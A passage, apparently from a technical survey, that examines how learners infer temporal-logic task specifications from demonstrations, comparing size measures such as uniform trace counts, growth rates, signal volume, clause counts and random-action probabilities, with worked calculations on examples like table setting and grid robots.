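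Many specifications therefore have the same size. "Always p", "always p or q" and "always p and q" all have size 0, and so does a contradiction. "Eventually p", "eventually p and q" and "p infinitely often" all have size 1. Of two ordinary rules for handling requests, "every request gets a grant at some later time" has size 1 and "every request gets a grant at the next step" has size 0 (own calculations).

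When both sizes are 1, the likelihood ratio is 1 and demonstrations cannot distinguish the specifications, even if one is much stricter than the other. When both are 0, the ratio is 0/0 and the size principle cannot be used to compare them. The metric that Íncer Romeo and colleagues build on their measure has the same problem. It defines the distance between two formulas as the size of the set where they disagree, so "always p" is at distance zero from "false".

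The weighted version does not help here. Uniform coin tosses put all the weight on infinite sequences in which p is true half of the time in the long run. Multiplying by a density g can shift weight among those sequences but cannot give weight to a set that had none. So "always p" still has size 0 under every g, and no g can represent a world in which p is true 90% of the time in the long run (own observation).

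### Longer demonstrations and finer sampling

Real demonstrations end, so a learner can count only sequences of T steps. Every satisfiable rule about those steps then has positive size. Íncer Romeo and colleagues plotted the sizes of common types of formula with horizons of up to five and found them evenly spread. But as T grows, many of these sizes move towards 0 or 1, and the evidence from a demonstration depends heavily on the choice of T.

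Suppose someone carries a cup across a room and keeps it upright all the way. The rule may be "always upright" or the weaker "always upright or empty". At each step, half of the label combinations satisfy the first rule and three quarters satisfy the second. A demonstration of T steps therefore favours the stricter rule by a factor of 1.5 to the power T. For "eventually" rules, the effect is reversed. The next table compares the two kinds of rule (own calculations).

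| Steps in one demonstration | Odds for "always p" over "always p or q" | Odds for "eventually p and q" over "eventually p" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 1.0000000000003 to 1 |

With 100 steps, a single demonstration makes the stricter "always" rule almost certain, but doubling the odds in favour of the stricter "eventually" rule would take about two trillion demonstrations.

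The step count is often just a setting in the recording software. If the walk across the room takes ten seconds, recording once a second gives odds of 58 to 1, and recording ten times a second gives 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, even though the person did the same thing in both cases. Under the uniform measure, each new frame is an independent chance to tip the cup, but a cup that is upright in one frame will almost certainly be upright a tenth of a second later.

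Finer sampling can also reverse a ranking. Take the specifications "always p or q" and "p and q at the start", neither of which implies the other. The second has size 1/4 however many samples are taken. The first has size 0.32 with four samples, which makes it the larger, but 0.24 with five, which makes it the smaller.

A base measure in which labels persist avoids this. Suppose "upright" and "empty" each start true or false with equal probability and then switch at random, independently of each other, about once every five seconds. Over ten seconds, the odds for "always upright" against "always upright or empty" are about 3.3 to 1, whether the learner samples once or ten times a second (own calculation). But this measure needs an estimate of how quickly labels change, and the uniform count was attractive because it didn't. Another option is to merge repeated labels before counting.

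### Growth rate instead of size

One can also keep the uniform count and measure how fast it grows with the horizon T. For many specifications, the number of satisfying sequences grows roughly like a constant times λ to the power T. The growth rate λ is the average number of choices left open per step, and its logarithm is the entropy of the specification. With two propositions, there are four label combinations per step. "Always p" has growth rate 2 and "always p or q" has growth rate 3, so the growth rate again distinguishes the two rules, even though both have size 0 in the limit.

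The growth rate ignores constant factors. The rule "whenever p holds, q holds at the next step" allows 4, 12, 36 and 108 sequences at lengths 1 to 4, so its growth rate is also 3. It ties with "always p or q", although it allows a third more sequences at every length (own calculation). "Eventually p" and "p infinitely often" also still tie, because both have the largest possible growth rate. Comparing growth rates therefore works for rules that restrict every step, but not for goals to reach.

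Asarin, Blockelet and colleagues studied how well operators with time limits approximate operators without them as the limits grow, in *Asymptotic behaviour in temporal logic*. A goal with a deadline can have a lower growth rate than the same goal without one. For a single proposition p, the rule "p at least once in every b consecutive steps" has a growth rate of about 1.62 for b = 2 and 1.84 for b = 3. As b grows, the rate approaches 2, the growth rate of "p infinitely often", so in this case the unlimited rule approximates a long deadline well.

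By contrast, the rule "after at most b steps, p for ever" has a growth rate of 1 for every b, since nothing is left to choose after the deadline. Without a deadline the growth rate is 2, because any finite sequence could be the beginning of a trace that settles on p later (own examples). Asarin and colleagues give algorithms that compute the limiting entropy for two fragments of a temporal logic with adjustable time limits, and their results can be used to decide whether that limit equals the entropy of the formula without time limits.

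The growth rate is not a base measure, however, because a measure adds the sizes of disjoint sets, whereas the growth rate of their union is the larger of their two growth rates. For example, "always p, or always not p" allows twice as many sequences as "always p" but has the same growth rate. The argument for the size principle therefore doesn't support using growth rates instead of sizes. A learner that used them would also treat a ten-minute demonstration as no more informative than a ten-second one, although the longer one may have offered many more opportunities to break the rule.

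*The Density of Linear-time Properties* (Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2018) defines the density of a property at length n as the fraction of lassos of length n that satisfy it. At a fixed length, this separates some specifications whose densities both tend to zero as n grows. With lassos of length 10, "always p" has density 0.001, while "from some point on, always p" has density 0.1, because only the lasso's loop has to satisfy p (own calculation). Finkbeiner and Torfah also show that the density of some properties oscillates without converging, so there may be no limiting value for a learner to use.

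### Volume and the choice of coordinates

Label sequences can be counted, but many specifications concern continuous signals, such as a temperature or a speed over time. Engineers often write these specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), which replaces propositions with inequalities and gives the temporal operators time limits, as in "for the next ten seconds, x stays below 0.4". The obvious counterpart of a uniform count for these signals is volume, which depends on the choice of coordinates.

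If x lies between 0 and 1, the condition "x is at most 0.6" has size 0.6 and "x is at least 0.5" has size 0.5, so the second is smaller. If we record the square of x instead, the same conditions become "at most 0.36" and "at least 0.25", with sizes 0.36 and 0.75, so the first is smaller. This could easily happen in practice, since one engineer may log a vehicle's speed and another its kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of the speed.

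Suppose the conditions apply at each of ten steps and one demonstration keeps x at 0.55 throughout. The demonstration then favours "at least 0.5" by about 6 to 1 in the first coordinate, but "at most 0.6" by about 1,500 to 1 in the second (own calculation).

Volume also requires a finite range. Suppose a signal starts at zero and we compare "below 40" with "above 30". If the largest possible value is 60, the sizes are 0.67 and 0.5. If it is 100, they are 0.4 and 0.7, so a designer who enters a generous maximum to be safe can reverse the ranking.

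*Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae* (Madsen, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2018) defines one of its distances by volume. Each time step is a dimension, each signal is a point, and the distance between two formulas is proportional to the volume of the signals on which they disagree. The algorithm, however, computes an area in a plane with time on one axis and value on the other. It divides each value by a user-supplied maximum, then covers the plane with boxes that a satisfying signal may pass through.

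The difference matters when inferring size. One of their examples uses signals between 0 and 1 at 21 time points. "Always between 0.2 and 0.4" covers an area of 0.20. "At some time between 0.2 and 0.4" covers only 0.01, because the algorithm replaces "at some time" with a choice of one short window and measures only that window. Every signal that satisfies the "always" rule also satisfies the "at some time" rule, so no base measure could make the "always" rule larger. The true volumes are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for "always" and 0.99 for "at some time" (own calculation).

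Area works better for Madsen and colleagues in their own application. They wanted a genetic circuit in *E. coli* that could produce both a low and a high output, and they had built two candidates, one with a constant output and one that responded to a sugar. On how often each circuit met either requirement, the constant circuit scored 1.0 and the responsive one 0.83, although the constant circuit could produce only the low output. Measured by area, the responsive circuit was about twice as close to the combined requirement, at a distance of 0.30 against 0.64. Area measures how much of a desired range a system covers, not how surprising a demonstration would be if its author had no rule in mind.

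### Random signals in place of volume

*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) replaces volume with a probability distribution, defined by a program that generates random signals. The program draws a starting value from a normal distribution, then draws the signal's total variation, which is the sum of all its rises and falls. It divides this total at random among 100 steps, reverses direction at each step with probability 0.1, and joins the points with straight lines. The resulting distribution, which the paper calls its base measure, gives higher probability to simple signals that change little.

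It removes much of the problem with sampling rates. A signal made of straight lines reaches its highest value at a joint, so checking "always below 1" at extra points between joints cannot change the answer (own observation). The size of that rule therefore stays the same however finely a learner samples the generated signals.

Bortolussi and colleagues use the base measure mainly to compare formulas by their robustness, the margin by which a signal satisfies or violates a formula. For example, a constant signal at 0.3 satisfies "always below 0.4" with robustness 0.1. Two formulas are similar if their robustness tends to be high and low on the same random signals. Size corresponds to a simpler quantity, the probability that a random signal satisfies the formula.

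They also tested whether similarity to other formulas could predict this probability without generating signals for each new formula. With 1,000 training formulas and three-dimensional signals, the median relative error was 0.8%, but at the 99th percentile the error was about 82 times the true value. The large errors occurred for formulas with probabilities close to zero. The size principle favours these formulas most strongly, so a learner should estimate their sizes directly.

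Bortolussi and colleagues also tested whether one base measure could serve for different systems. They predicted the average robustness of formulas on models of random processes from biology. Similarities computed with the general-purpose generator gave better predictions than those computed with the process's own signals. They attribute this to the generator's wider coverage, since a process with very uniform signals rarely produces one on which two similar formulas differ. Median relative errors for the normalised version of robustness were 1.6%, 2.6% and 7% on three processes.

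This result supports using a broad base measure to tell formulas apart. It does not mean that a formula has the same size under every process, because the predictor still learned from robustness values measured on the specific process. The method also rescales each signal by its sample mean and standard deviation, which requires some data from the system. Rescaling removes differences in units, such as metres or feet, but not the difference between x and its square. Because the generated signals mostly stay between −3 and 3, the conditions "x above 10" and "x above 10 million" both have sizes close to zero and are practically indistinguishable.

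Later work has mostly kept this kind of base measure and built on the similarities. *Bridging Logic and Learning* (2025) trains a neural network to recover a formula from its position in the space of similarities. *Guided by Stars* (2025) compares signals with formulas, not just formulas with each other, to explain how a classifier sorts time series. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (Candussio, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) trains a Transformer on 3.3 million formulas to reproduce the similarities from a formula's text. The Transformer's agreement with the original method exceeds 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it doesn't have to evaluate signals each time. Its weights encode the base measure, so changing the measure means retraining the network.

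*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) defines the distance between two formulas by their robustness over a chosen set of admissible trajectories, and contrasts this with the distances of Madsen and colleagues. If a random process stays within the set, the distance between the outputs that two formulas produce from it is at most the distance between the formulas. The set can reflect what a system is able to do, but membership alone does not make one admissible trajectory more probable than another.

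### The case for a uniform count

Despite these faults, people count uniformly mainly because they often have nothing better. A learner may have formulas and a few recordings from a machine whose dynamics nobody has modelled. Uniform counting still gives an answer, and anyone with the same formula can check it. If a measure relies on a simulator, the simulator's errors carry over to it, and two teams with different simulators will get different sizes for the same specification.

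A formula also has the same size for every system, as long as the horizon stays the same. An engineer can therefore measure a library of requirements once and reuse the results for every building, robot or circuit. This suits the tasks that Íncer Romeo and colleagues and Brizzio and colleagues had in mind. They compare written requirements with each other, so there is no demonstrator whose behaviour the measure would have to describe.

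This constancy holds for a single formula, but two formulas that express the same requirement can differ in measure. Suppose one team's robot has a sensor for "on a coloured tile", while another's has separate sensors for red and yellow. The first team writes "always coloured" and the second writes "always red or yellow". Over ten steps, the first formula's measure is 58 times smaller than the second's, although both formulas describe the same behaviour on a floor with only those two colours (own example).

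A uniform count can also incorporate knowledge of the world. Torfah and Zimmermann describe how to encode a system's possible transitions in the formula, so that the count covers only what the system can do. In the corridor example, this would leave 8 of the 64 label sequences, and the raw count would become the feasible count. Without this knowledge, uniform counting suits a panel of independent switches, where any combination can follow any other, much better than it suits a moving robot, whose position at one step largely determines its labels at the next.

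## Counting clauses instead of behaviours

A learner can avoid weighting traces if it judges a specification by the number of requirements in its formula. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) proposed a likelihood that doubles with every clause, where a clause is one of the requirements joined by "and". The true probability of a demonstration depends on the dynamics and the demonstrator, and they wanted a substitute that works in any domain when the learner knows neither. In the 2023 journal version, Shah and colleagues added learning from unacceptable examples.

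### The template and the priors

Every candidate formula combines three kinds of clause. "Always" clauses require a condition to hold throughout, such as wrists staying away from the centrepiece of a dinner table. "Eventually" clauses require the demonstrator to complete a subtask. Ordering clauses forbid one subtask until another is complete.

The "eventually" and ordering clauses can depend on the initial situation. For example, the dessert spoon has to go on the table only if the menu includes dessert. If the large plate comes before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl, the template also includes a clause that puts the large plate before the bowl. This clause is redundant when the menu calls for a small plate, but otherwise it is the only one that keeps those two in order (own example).

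The prior includes each possible "always" and "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. For the ordering clauses, Shah and colleagues compared three priors. The first puts all the subtasks in a single chain. The second shuffles them and cuts the sequence after each subtask with probability 0.3, which leaves several separate chains. The third builds a forest of trees in which each subtask precedes everything below it, and tends to produce longer chains than the second.

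### A fair coin for every clause

A formula with k clauses has 2ᵏ possible combinations of true and false clauses. In the absence of other information, Shah and colleagues give each combination the same probability, following Laplace's classical interpretation. Only one combination makes every clause true, so the formula's size is 1/2ᵏ. If a demonstration x satisfies both S and T, then

P(x | S) / P(x | T) = 2^(k_S − k_T),

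where k_S and k_T are the numbers of clauses.

This amounts to tossing a fair coin independently for each clause. According to the journal version, the likelihood agrees with that of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method if the demonstrator almost always succeeds and random behaviour satisfies each clause with probability one half.

A demonstration that violates a formula does not rule it out. Shah and colleagues instead chose a penalty meant to cancel the contribution of four satisfying demonstrations. Unacceptable examples provide little evidence about a formula's size, because almost every combination of satisfied and violated clauses violates a long formula. If a five-clause formula and a ten-clause formula both reject an example, the likelihood is only about 3% higher for the shorter one (own calculation).

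In the four-cell corridor, "never red" and "reach yellow" have one clause each, so they count as the same size. Their combination has two clauses, so each demonstration favours it over "reach yellow" alone by 2 to 1. The ratio was 1 to 1 with the feasible count and 8 to 1 with the raw count. Counting clauses ignores the layout, so a clause about a threat in a far corner counts as much as one about a threat on the direct route.

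When size is measured by counting clauses, the recording rate does not affect it. "Always upright" has size 1/2 whether the recording has ten frames or a hundred, whereas under a uniform count of label sequences its size shrinks with every added frame.

### Simulated waypoints

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on an agent that visits waypoints on a two-dimensional plane while avoiding five threats, whose positions changed randomly between demonstrations. They compared the clause count with a likelihood that ignores size and equals 1 − ε for a demonstration that satisfies the formula and ε for one that does not.

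To score an inferred formula, they divided the number of clauses it shares with the true formula by the number that appear in either. If the true formula has ten clauses and the learner finds eight of them and no others, the score is 0.8 (own example). They averaged this score over the learner's posterior distribution.

The size-blind learner drifted towards uninformative formulas on the task with four waypoints in a fixed order. On the same task, the clause-counting learner concentrated on fewer formulas as demonstrations accumulated. The size-blind learner did not, because only its prior could distinguish between the formulas that fitted the demonstrations.

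The choice of prior also mattered. The forest prior found more of the correct orderings from a few demonstrations, but had not recovered the complete specification after 30. The prior with several chains recovered it exactly from the larger training sets.

Both priors did well on two looser tasks with five waypoints, given ten or more demonstrations. The true formula was among the five most probable when waypoints 1, 3 and 5 had a fixed order and the other two were free, and it was the most probable when no order was required.

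A rough calculation shows why ten demonstrations can be enough in the unordered case. There are 20 possible clauses of the form "i before j". If the agent visits all five waypoints in random order, each clause has a one-in-two chance of holding in each demonstration. After ten demonstrations, the expected number of these false clauses not yet violated is therefore only 20/1,024, or about 0.02 (own calculation).

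The method was also fairly fast for its time. Inference took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50, and it needed no simulator of the domain. TempLogIn, an earlier algorithm that searches formulas in order of length, took 33 minutes with three clauses and had not finished after 24 hours with five clauses.

### Setting a dinner table

Six people then gave 71 demonstrations of setting a table with up to eight pieces, in four configurations that depended on the food. They had to avoid the centrepiece, place every required piece, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order.

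With the several-chain prior, the true formula was among the five most probable for every size of training set. The forest prior added orderings that were not part of the task. Even with all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula had one extra constraint, which required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Shah and colleagues found that only four of the 71 demonstrations violated it, and they describe such orderings as over-constraining the problem without causing incorrect behaviour. A robot that obeyed this one would set the table correctly, but it would have to wait for the fork even if only the spoon was within reach.

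The fair coin did not cause this mistake. The task does not restrict the order of the fork and the spoon, so half of the permitted orders put the fork first, and the factor of 2 is right whenever the table needs both. If people chose among those orders at random, the probability of at most four violations in 71 such demonstrations would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ (own calculation). People evidently have habits, like the demonstrator in the corridor who always went right. The likelihood also doubles for configurations without a spoon, even though they satisfy the clause automatically.

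The same tendency appeared in a test on 24 simulated air-combat missions, which an expert judged against three objectives. For the objective of losing no more than 25% of friendly aircraft, the inferred formula included that limit but also required heavy enemy losses and the release of weapons, neither of which was necessary. Shah and colleagues attributed the additions to how often these events accompanied success.

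Even so, when the training data contained only successful missions, the method recognised 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures on the three objectives. A transformer classifier trained on the same data labelled every mission a success. When the training data also included failures, the transformer did better on two of the three objectives.

### Orderings that cannot happen

Counting clauses treats each clause as an independent fair coin flip, which is wrong when clauses depend on one another. Suppose a demonstrator completes each of n subtasks exactly once, and one specification requires a fixed order while another allows any order. The fixed order adds one clause for every pair of subtasks, or n(n − 1)/2 clauses, so the clause count favours it by a factor of 2^(n(n−1)/2) per demonstration. But only n! orders are possible, so if they are equally likely, the factor should be n! (own calculations).

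| Subtasks | Ordering clauses | Factor from clauses | Possible orders | Overstatement after ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 18 times |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 18,000 times |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 2 × 10⁹ times |
| 8 | 28 | 268,435,456 | 40,320 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ times |

With three subtasks, the three coins have eight possible results, but two of these are cycles, such as "A before B, B before C and C before A", which no ordering can satisfy. With five subtasks, 904 of the 1,024 results contain a cycle. As with the raw count in the corridor, giving weight to impossible outcomes makes a strict rule look rarer than it is.

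Counting clauses instead of behaviours can change a learner's conclusion after a single demonstration. Suppose the learner initially considers a fixed order of five subtasks 500 times less probable than no order. After one demonstration, the odds should be about 4 to 1 against the fixed order, but counting clauses makes them 2 to 1 in favour.

Counting clauses can also reverse a ranking. In the task where waypoints 1, 3 and 5 had a fixed order, the true rule has three ordering clauses, and 20 of the 120 possible orders satisfy it. The rival rule "visit waypoint 1 before all the others" has four ordering clauses, but 24 orders satisfy it. If a demonstration fits both rules, counting orders favours the true rule by 1.2 to 1, while counting clauses favours the rival by 2 to 1. More data would soon correct this mistake. If the demonstrator chooses at random among the 20 permitted orders, each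 demonstration has a 40% chance of ruling out the rival.

Statisticians who infer rankings count the orders themselves. A linear extension of a partial order is a complete order that respects it. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) describes the noise-free case, in which the observed orders are drawn uniformly from the linear extensions. The likelihood is then highest for the partial order that has the fewest linear extensions while remaining consistent with the observed orders. This is the size principle, with size measured by counting orders.

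*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) starts from the same model, but also considers drawing each item at random from those that can come next, which gives different probabilities. If A must precede B and C is free, the possible orders are ABC, ACB and CAB. A uniform draw gives each a probability of one third, but choosing step by step gives CAB one half, because only A or C can come first. So even a learner that counts orders needs a rule for weighting them.

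For the chains and forests in the priors of Shah and colleagues, the number of orders is easy to compute. With n subtasks, it is n! divided by the product of the subtasks' branch sizes, where a subtask's branch size is the number of subtasks in its branch, including itself. The chain of waypoints 1, 3 and 5 with two free waypoints has 120 / (3 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 1) = 20 orders. A learner could therefore correct the ordering part of the likelihood without a simulator.

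### One set of traces, several sizes

A clause count also depends on how someone writes the formula. The journal version has an example with two subtasks, which can be written as "eventually A", "eventually B" and "no B until A". In LTL, "until" requires A to happen at some point, so the formula describes the same traces with or without "eventually A". Yet the longer version gains a factor of 2 per demonstration, or 1,024 after ten (own calculation).

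Redundancy can even put a larger set ahead of a smaller one inside it. Take these two rules for three subtasks, assuming that all three are required (own example):

- A, then B, then C: three ordering clauses and "eventually C", four in total
- A before both B and C: two ordering clauses and three "eventually" clauses, five in total

Every trace that satisfies the strict rule also satisfies the looser one, which allows the order A, C, B as well. The clause count nevertheless favours the looser rule by 2 to 1, which no base measure could do. Adding the redundant "eventually A" and "eventually B" to the strict rule gives it six clauses and reverses the preference.

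In Shah and colleagues' method, the prior limits this problem. It includes each "eventually" clause with probability 0.8, which makes the six-clause version 16 times as probable as the four-clause version (own calculation). Someone who applies the count to handwritten formulas doesn't have this protection. One engineer may write five clauses, "always avoid threat 1" and so on, while another defines a single proposition for being clear of all five threats and writes one clause. The first formula gains a factor of 32 per demonstration and the second a factor of 2, although both permit the same behaviour.

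The similarity score has the same weakness because it compares clauses rather than traces. The two versions of "A before B" have a similarity of only 2/3. A score below 1 in the experiments may therefore reflect a real mistake or a missing redundant clause.

### Later uses and alternatives

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) uses the clause count in a system that also asks a teacher questions. The learner starts from two demonstrations, then performs the task in the way whose acceptability is most uncertain. For example, if it has not established whether the plate must precede the bowl, it places only the bowl and asks the teacher whether that is acceptable.

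In simulations with one to six questions, a learner given extra demonstrations instead of questions became about as confident as one that asked questions, but matched the true formula less well. The researchers suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations push the learner towards over-constrained formulas. Questions help because the robot tries things the demonstrator didn't happen to do. In the user study, all 27 participants with reported results taught a robot to set a table without errors, using two demonstrations and three questions. The robot's most probable formula was exactly right for 16 of them.

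The learner uses the same likelihood for its own attempts as for demonstrations, which is hard to justify. The robot chooses each attempt and the teacher only judges it, so this is weak sampling, and an acceptable attempt should rule out formulas without favouring the smaller ones among those left (own observation).

Ankit Shah's 2021 thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, let the robot choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a judgement, so it could learn the true specification even from a teacher who did not select informative examples. *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design* (Sobti, Shome and Kavraki, 2023) extended the Bayesian approach by choosing the environments in which people give demonstrations.

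Many other learners do the opposite and search for the shortest formula. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) minimises the number of subformulas, partly because short formulas are easier to interpret. This works because the method also uses examples of unacceptable behaviour, which rule out formulas that permit too much. With acceptable examples alone, the shortest formula may be one that almost any trace satisfies.

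Redundant clauses gain nothing in the method of Roy and Huang, which tries smaller formulas first and discards equivalent rivals.

Cuellar and colleagues kept the templates but replaced the fair coins with estimates from random placements. Suppose a random placement puts a can east of all the oranges one time in five. With three cans, the program gives the rule "every can is east of all the oranges" a chance of 0.008 per demonstration, whereas a fair coin for the clause would give 0.5 (own example). The program also skips any rule that follows from one already on its list.

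Multiplying by the number of cans still assumes that the objects are independent, which Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. With one orange and three cans at random positions, each can has a 1/2 chance of being east of the orange, so independence would give a probability of 1/8 that all three are. The actual probability is 1/4, because all three cans are east of the orange whenever it is the westernmost of the four objects (own calculation, ignoring the objects' widths).

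## Measuring size by the success of random actions

Cuellar and colleagues estimated how often objects placed at random would satisfy a rule. A learner can do the same for behaviour over time by letting an agent choose every action uniformly at random and using how often it satisfies the specification as the size. This requires a model of the environment, but size no longer depends on the wording of the formula or on label sequences that cannot occur.

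In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) used a random agent as a baseline before Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did. A trivial formula such as "always true" fits every demonstration, but it also fits random behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore search for short formulas that the demonstrations violate much less than a random agent would. They measure violation by the fewest time steps one would have to delete from a trace to make the formula hold, with later steps counting for less.

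The program subtracts one violation cost from the other, which limits how much a rare behaviour can count. Suppose the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, a version that Kasenberg and Scheutz considered and rejected because it treats small and large violations alike. If a random agent satisfies one rule 1% of the time and another 0.01% of the time, a perfect demonstration gives them nearly equal advantages of 0.99 and 0.9999. Under the size principle, each demonstration favours the rarer rule by 100 to 1 (own calculation), a ratio that a learner can get only by using a likelihood.

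### From maximum entropy to a likelihood

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) addresses a similar problem with reward functions. Many distributions over paths can match the average features of a set of demonstrations, such as the miles driven on motorways. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, because it favours no path more than matching those averages requires. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues apply this principle using whether the trace satisfies the specification S as the only feature.

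Each trace x has a weight w(x), the product of the probabilities of its state transitions given the actions taken. If every state offers the same number of actions, a uniformly random agent is equally likely to take any sequence of actions. Its probability of producing x, written m(x), is therefore w(x) divided by the total weight of all traces. The random-action probability m(S) is the sum of m(x) over the traces in S.

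Now suppose that the demonstrator satisfies S with probability q. The maximum-entropy distribution has the form

p(x) = w(x) × exp(λ s(x)) / Z,

where s(x) is 1 if x satisfies S and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The remaining number λ has to give S a total probability of q. Since s(x) has only two values, so does the exponential: it is some constant c for traces in S and 1 for all others. Let W be the total weight of the traces in S and V the total weight of the rest. Then

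Z = cW + V and cW / Z = q,

which gives c / Z = q / W and 1 / Z = (1 − q) / V. Substituting these values and dividing all the weights by their total, we get

p(x) = m(x) × q / m(S) if x is in S,

p(x) = m(x) × (1 − q) / (1 − m(S)) otherwise.

The model rescales the probabilities of a random agent's trajectories so that those satisfying the specification have total probability q. In the four-cell corridor without a draught, two of the eight trajectories reach yellow, so "reach yellow" has size 1/4. If the demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time, each of these two has probability 0.45 and each of the other six has probability 0.017 (own calculation).

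If the demonstrator always succeeds, q is 1 and the likelihood of a satisfying trace is m(x) / m(S). This is the size principle, with size measured as the probability that random actions satisfy the specification.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the distribution is only an approximation. Ziebart and colleagues obtain it by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) later replaced it with a version for agents that react to chance events.

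### Imperfect demonstrators and the comparison with chance

The learner does not know q, so it uses the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy S. If k of the n demonstrations do, then q = k/n, and the log-likelihood of S is n × D plus a term that is the same for every specification, where

D = q ln(q / m(S)) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − m(S))).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads as often as the demonstrator succeeds and one that lands heads as often as a random agent succeeds. When every demonstration satisfies S, D equals ln(1 / m(S)), which recovers the size principle.

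One failure no longer eliminates a specification. Suppose that nine of ten demonstrations satisfy a rule of size 0.1, while all ten satisfy a rule of size 0.5. The stricter rule is still favoured by about 42,000 to 1, because random agents satisfy it only one time in ten and would rarely do so in nine of ten attempts (own calculation). This tolerance is meant to allow for demonstrators' mistakes. To allow for sensor errors, Fahim and colleagues treat a recording as consistent with a formula if at most a fixed number of changes would turn it into a trace that satisfies the formula.

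D is the same for a rule and its opposite. In the corridor, "reach yellow" has size 1/4 and "never reach yellow" has size 3/4. If the demonstrator reaches yellow every time, the success rates are 1 and 0, and D is ln 4 for both, because a random agent is as unlikely to keep failing the easy rule as to keep satisfying the hard one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore give zero probability to any specification that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random actions would, and equal prior probability to the rest.

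This requirement can exclude the true rule when the rule is easy to satisfy and demonstrations are few. Suppose random actions satisfy the true rule 80% of the time and the demonstrator satisfies it 95% of the time. With three demonstrations, there is a 14% chance that at least one fails. If one does, the observed success rate is at most 67%, which is below the 80% for random actions, so the learner rejects the rule (own calculation).

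A specification that the environment forces on every agent has size 1, so it gets no credit when an agent satisfies it. For traces of fixed length, any specification of size 1 is also forced, because a random agent has some chance of producing every feasible trajectory, including any that violates the specification (own observation). In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) warns that a trained policy may satisfy its specification with probability 1 only because no behaviour could violate it.

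### Searching without computing every size

Checking whether five demonstrations satisfy a formula is fast, but computing the probability that random actions satisfy it is #P-complete in general. The search should therefore compute as few sizes as possible.

For a given number of satisfied demonstrations, a larger size never improves the score. So among nested specifications that fit the same demonstrations, the learner still needs only the innermost one's size, even when some demonstrations fail.

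Suppose a learner has five demonstrations and a chain of 1,000 specifications, each containing the one before. The number of demonstrations that fit never falls along the chain, so it takes at most six values. A binary search takes about ten checks to find where each value begins. The learner then computes at most six sizes instead of 1,000 (own example).

Most pools of candidates branch instead of forming a single chain, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arrange them in a diagram showing which specifications are known to contain others. Their program starts from the specification that no trace satisfies and works outwards to those that contain it. It skips a candidate if another one directly inside it fits just as many demonstrations. Otherwise, it computes the candidate's size and compares its score with the best so far.

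### The drying rule

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this search on the recharging task. Each of the 930 candidates added one requirement, generated by a small grammar, to the rules the robot already had. Each requirement was that a condition hold at all times or at least once, and the conditions combined colours with "not", "and", "since" and "if ... then". For example, one candidate required the robot to be wet before it entered lava.

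Given five demonstrations, the program computed 172 sizes and returned exactly the drying rule in about 95 seconds. Under this rule, whenever the robot is on yellow and has ever been on blue, it must not have been on blue since it was last on brown.

The pool also contained the rule "never touch blue". Any route that obeys it also obeys the drying rule, because a robot that stays out of the water cannot recharge while wet. If all five demonstrated routes had avoided water, the program would have preferred this stricter rule to the correct one. At least one route must therefore have crossed a blue tile (own inference).

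Bacchiani describes the same ambiguity in a trained agent that crosses a frozen lake. A clause of the formula requires the agent to visit a reset tile after it visits a trigger tile. One path visits both tiles, and another never visits the trigger tile. Both paths reach the goal in eight moves and satisfy the formula, but only the first uses the reset.

Including the known rules in every candidate also changed what the learner was comparing. If K is the known rules and all the demonstrations fit two possible additions, S and T, then the ratio of m(K and S) to m(K and T) depends only on the random traces that satisfy K, so episodes in which a random agent enters the lava or never recharges do not affect the comparison (own observation).

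The experiment was small. One reviewer of an earlier draft for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) found the theory strong but the experimental support weak. Another called the problem toy-sized and pointed out that the method depends heavily on how the pool is built, since it can score only the candidates in it. The grammar made the pool larger and less dependent on manual work, but the test still used a single grid and a pool that contained the right answer.

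### Computing the sizes

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues first estimated the sizes roughly by simulating random agents. Simulation works badly for demanding rules, which the size principle favours. If a random agent satisfies a rule once in a million episodes, a learner needs about 100 million episodes to estimate the size to within roughly 10%. With a thousand episodes, it will almost certainly see no successes and estimate the size as zero (own calculation).

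They then computed exact values by turning each episode into a string of bits. In the corridor without a draught, one bit per move records left or right, and the size is the share of strings that satisfy the specification. On a grid with four directions, each move needs two bits. A binary decision diagram, which tests one bit at a time and stores repeated parts only once, counts the satisfying strings without listing them all. Computing each size took 0.4 seconds on average, so the 172 sizes account for about 69 of the 95 seconds (own calculation).

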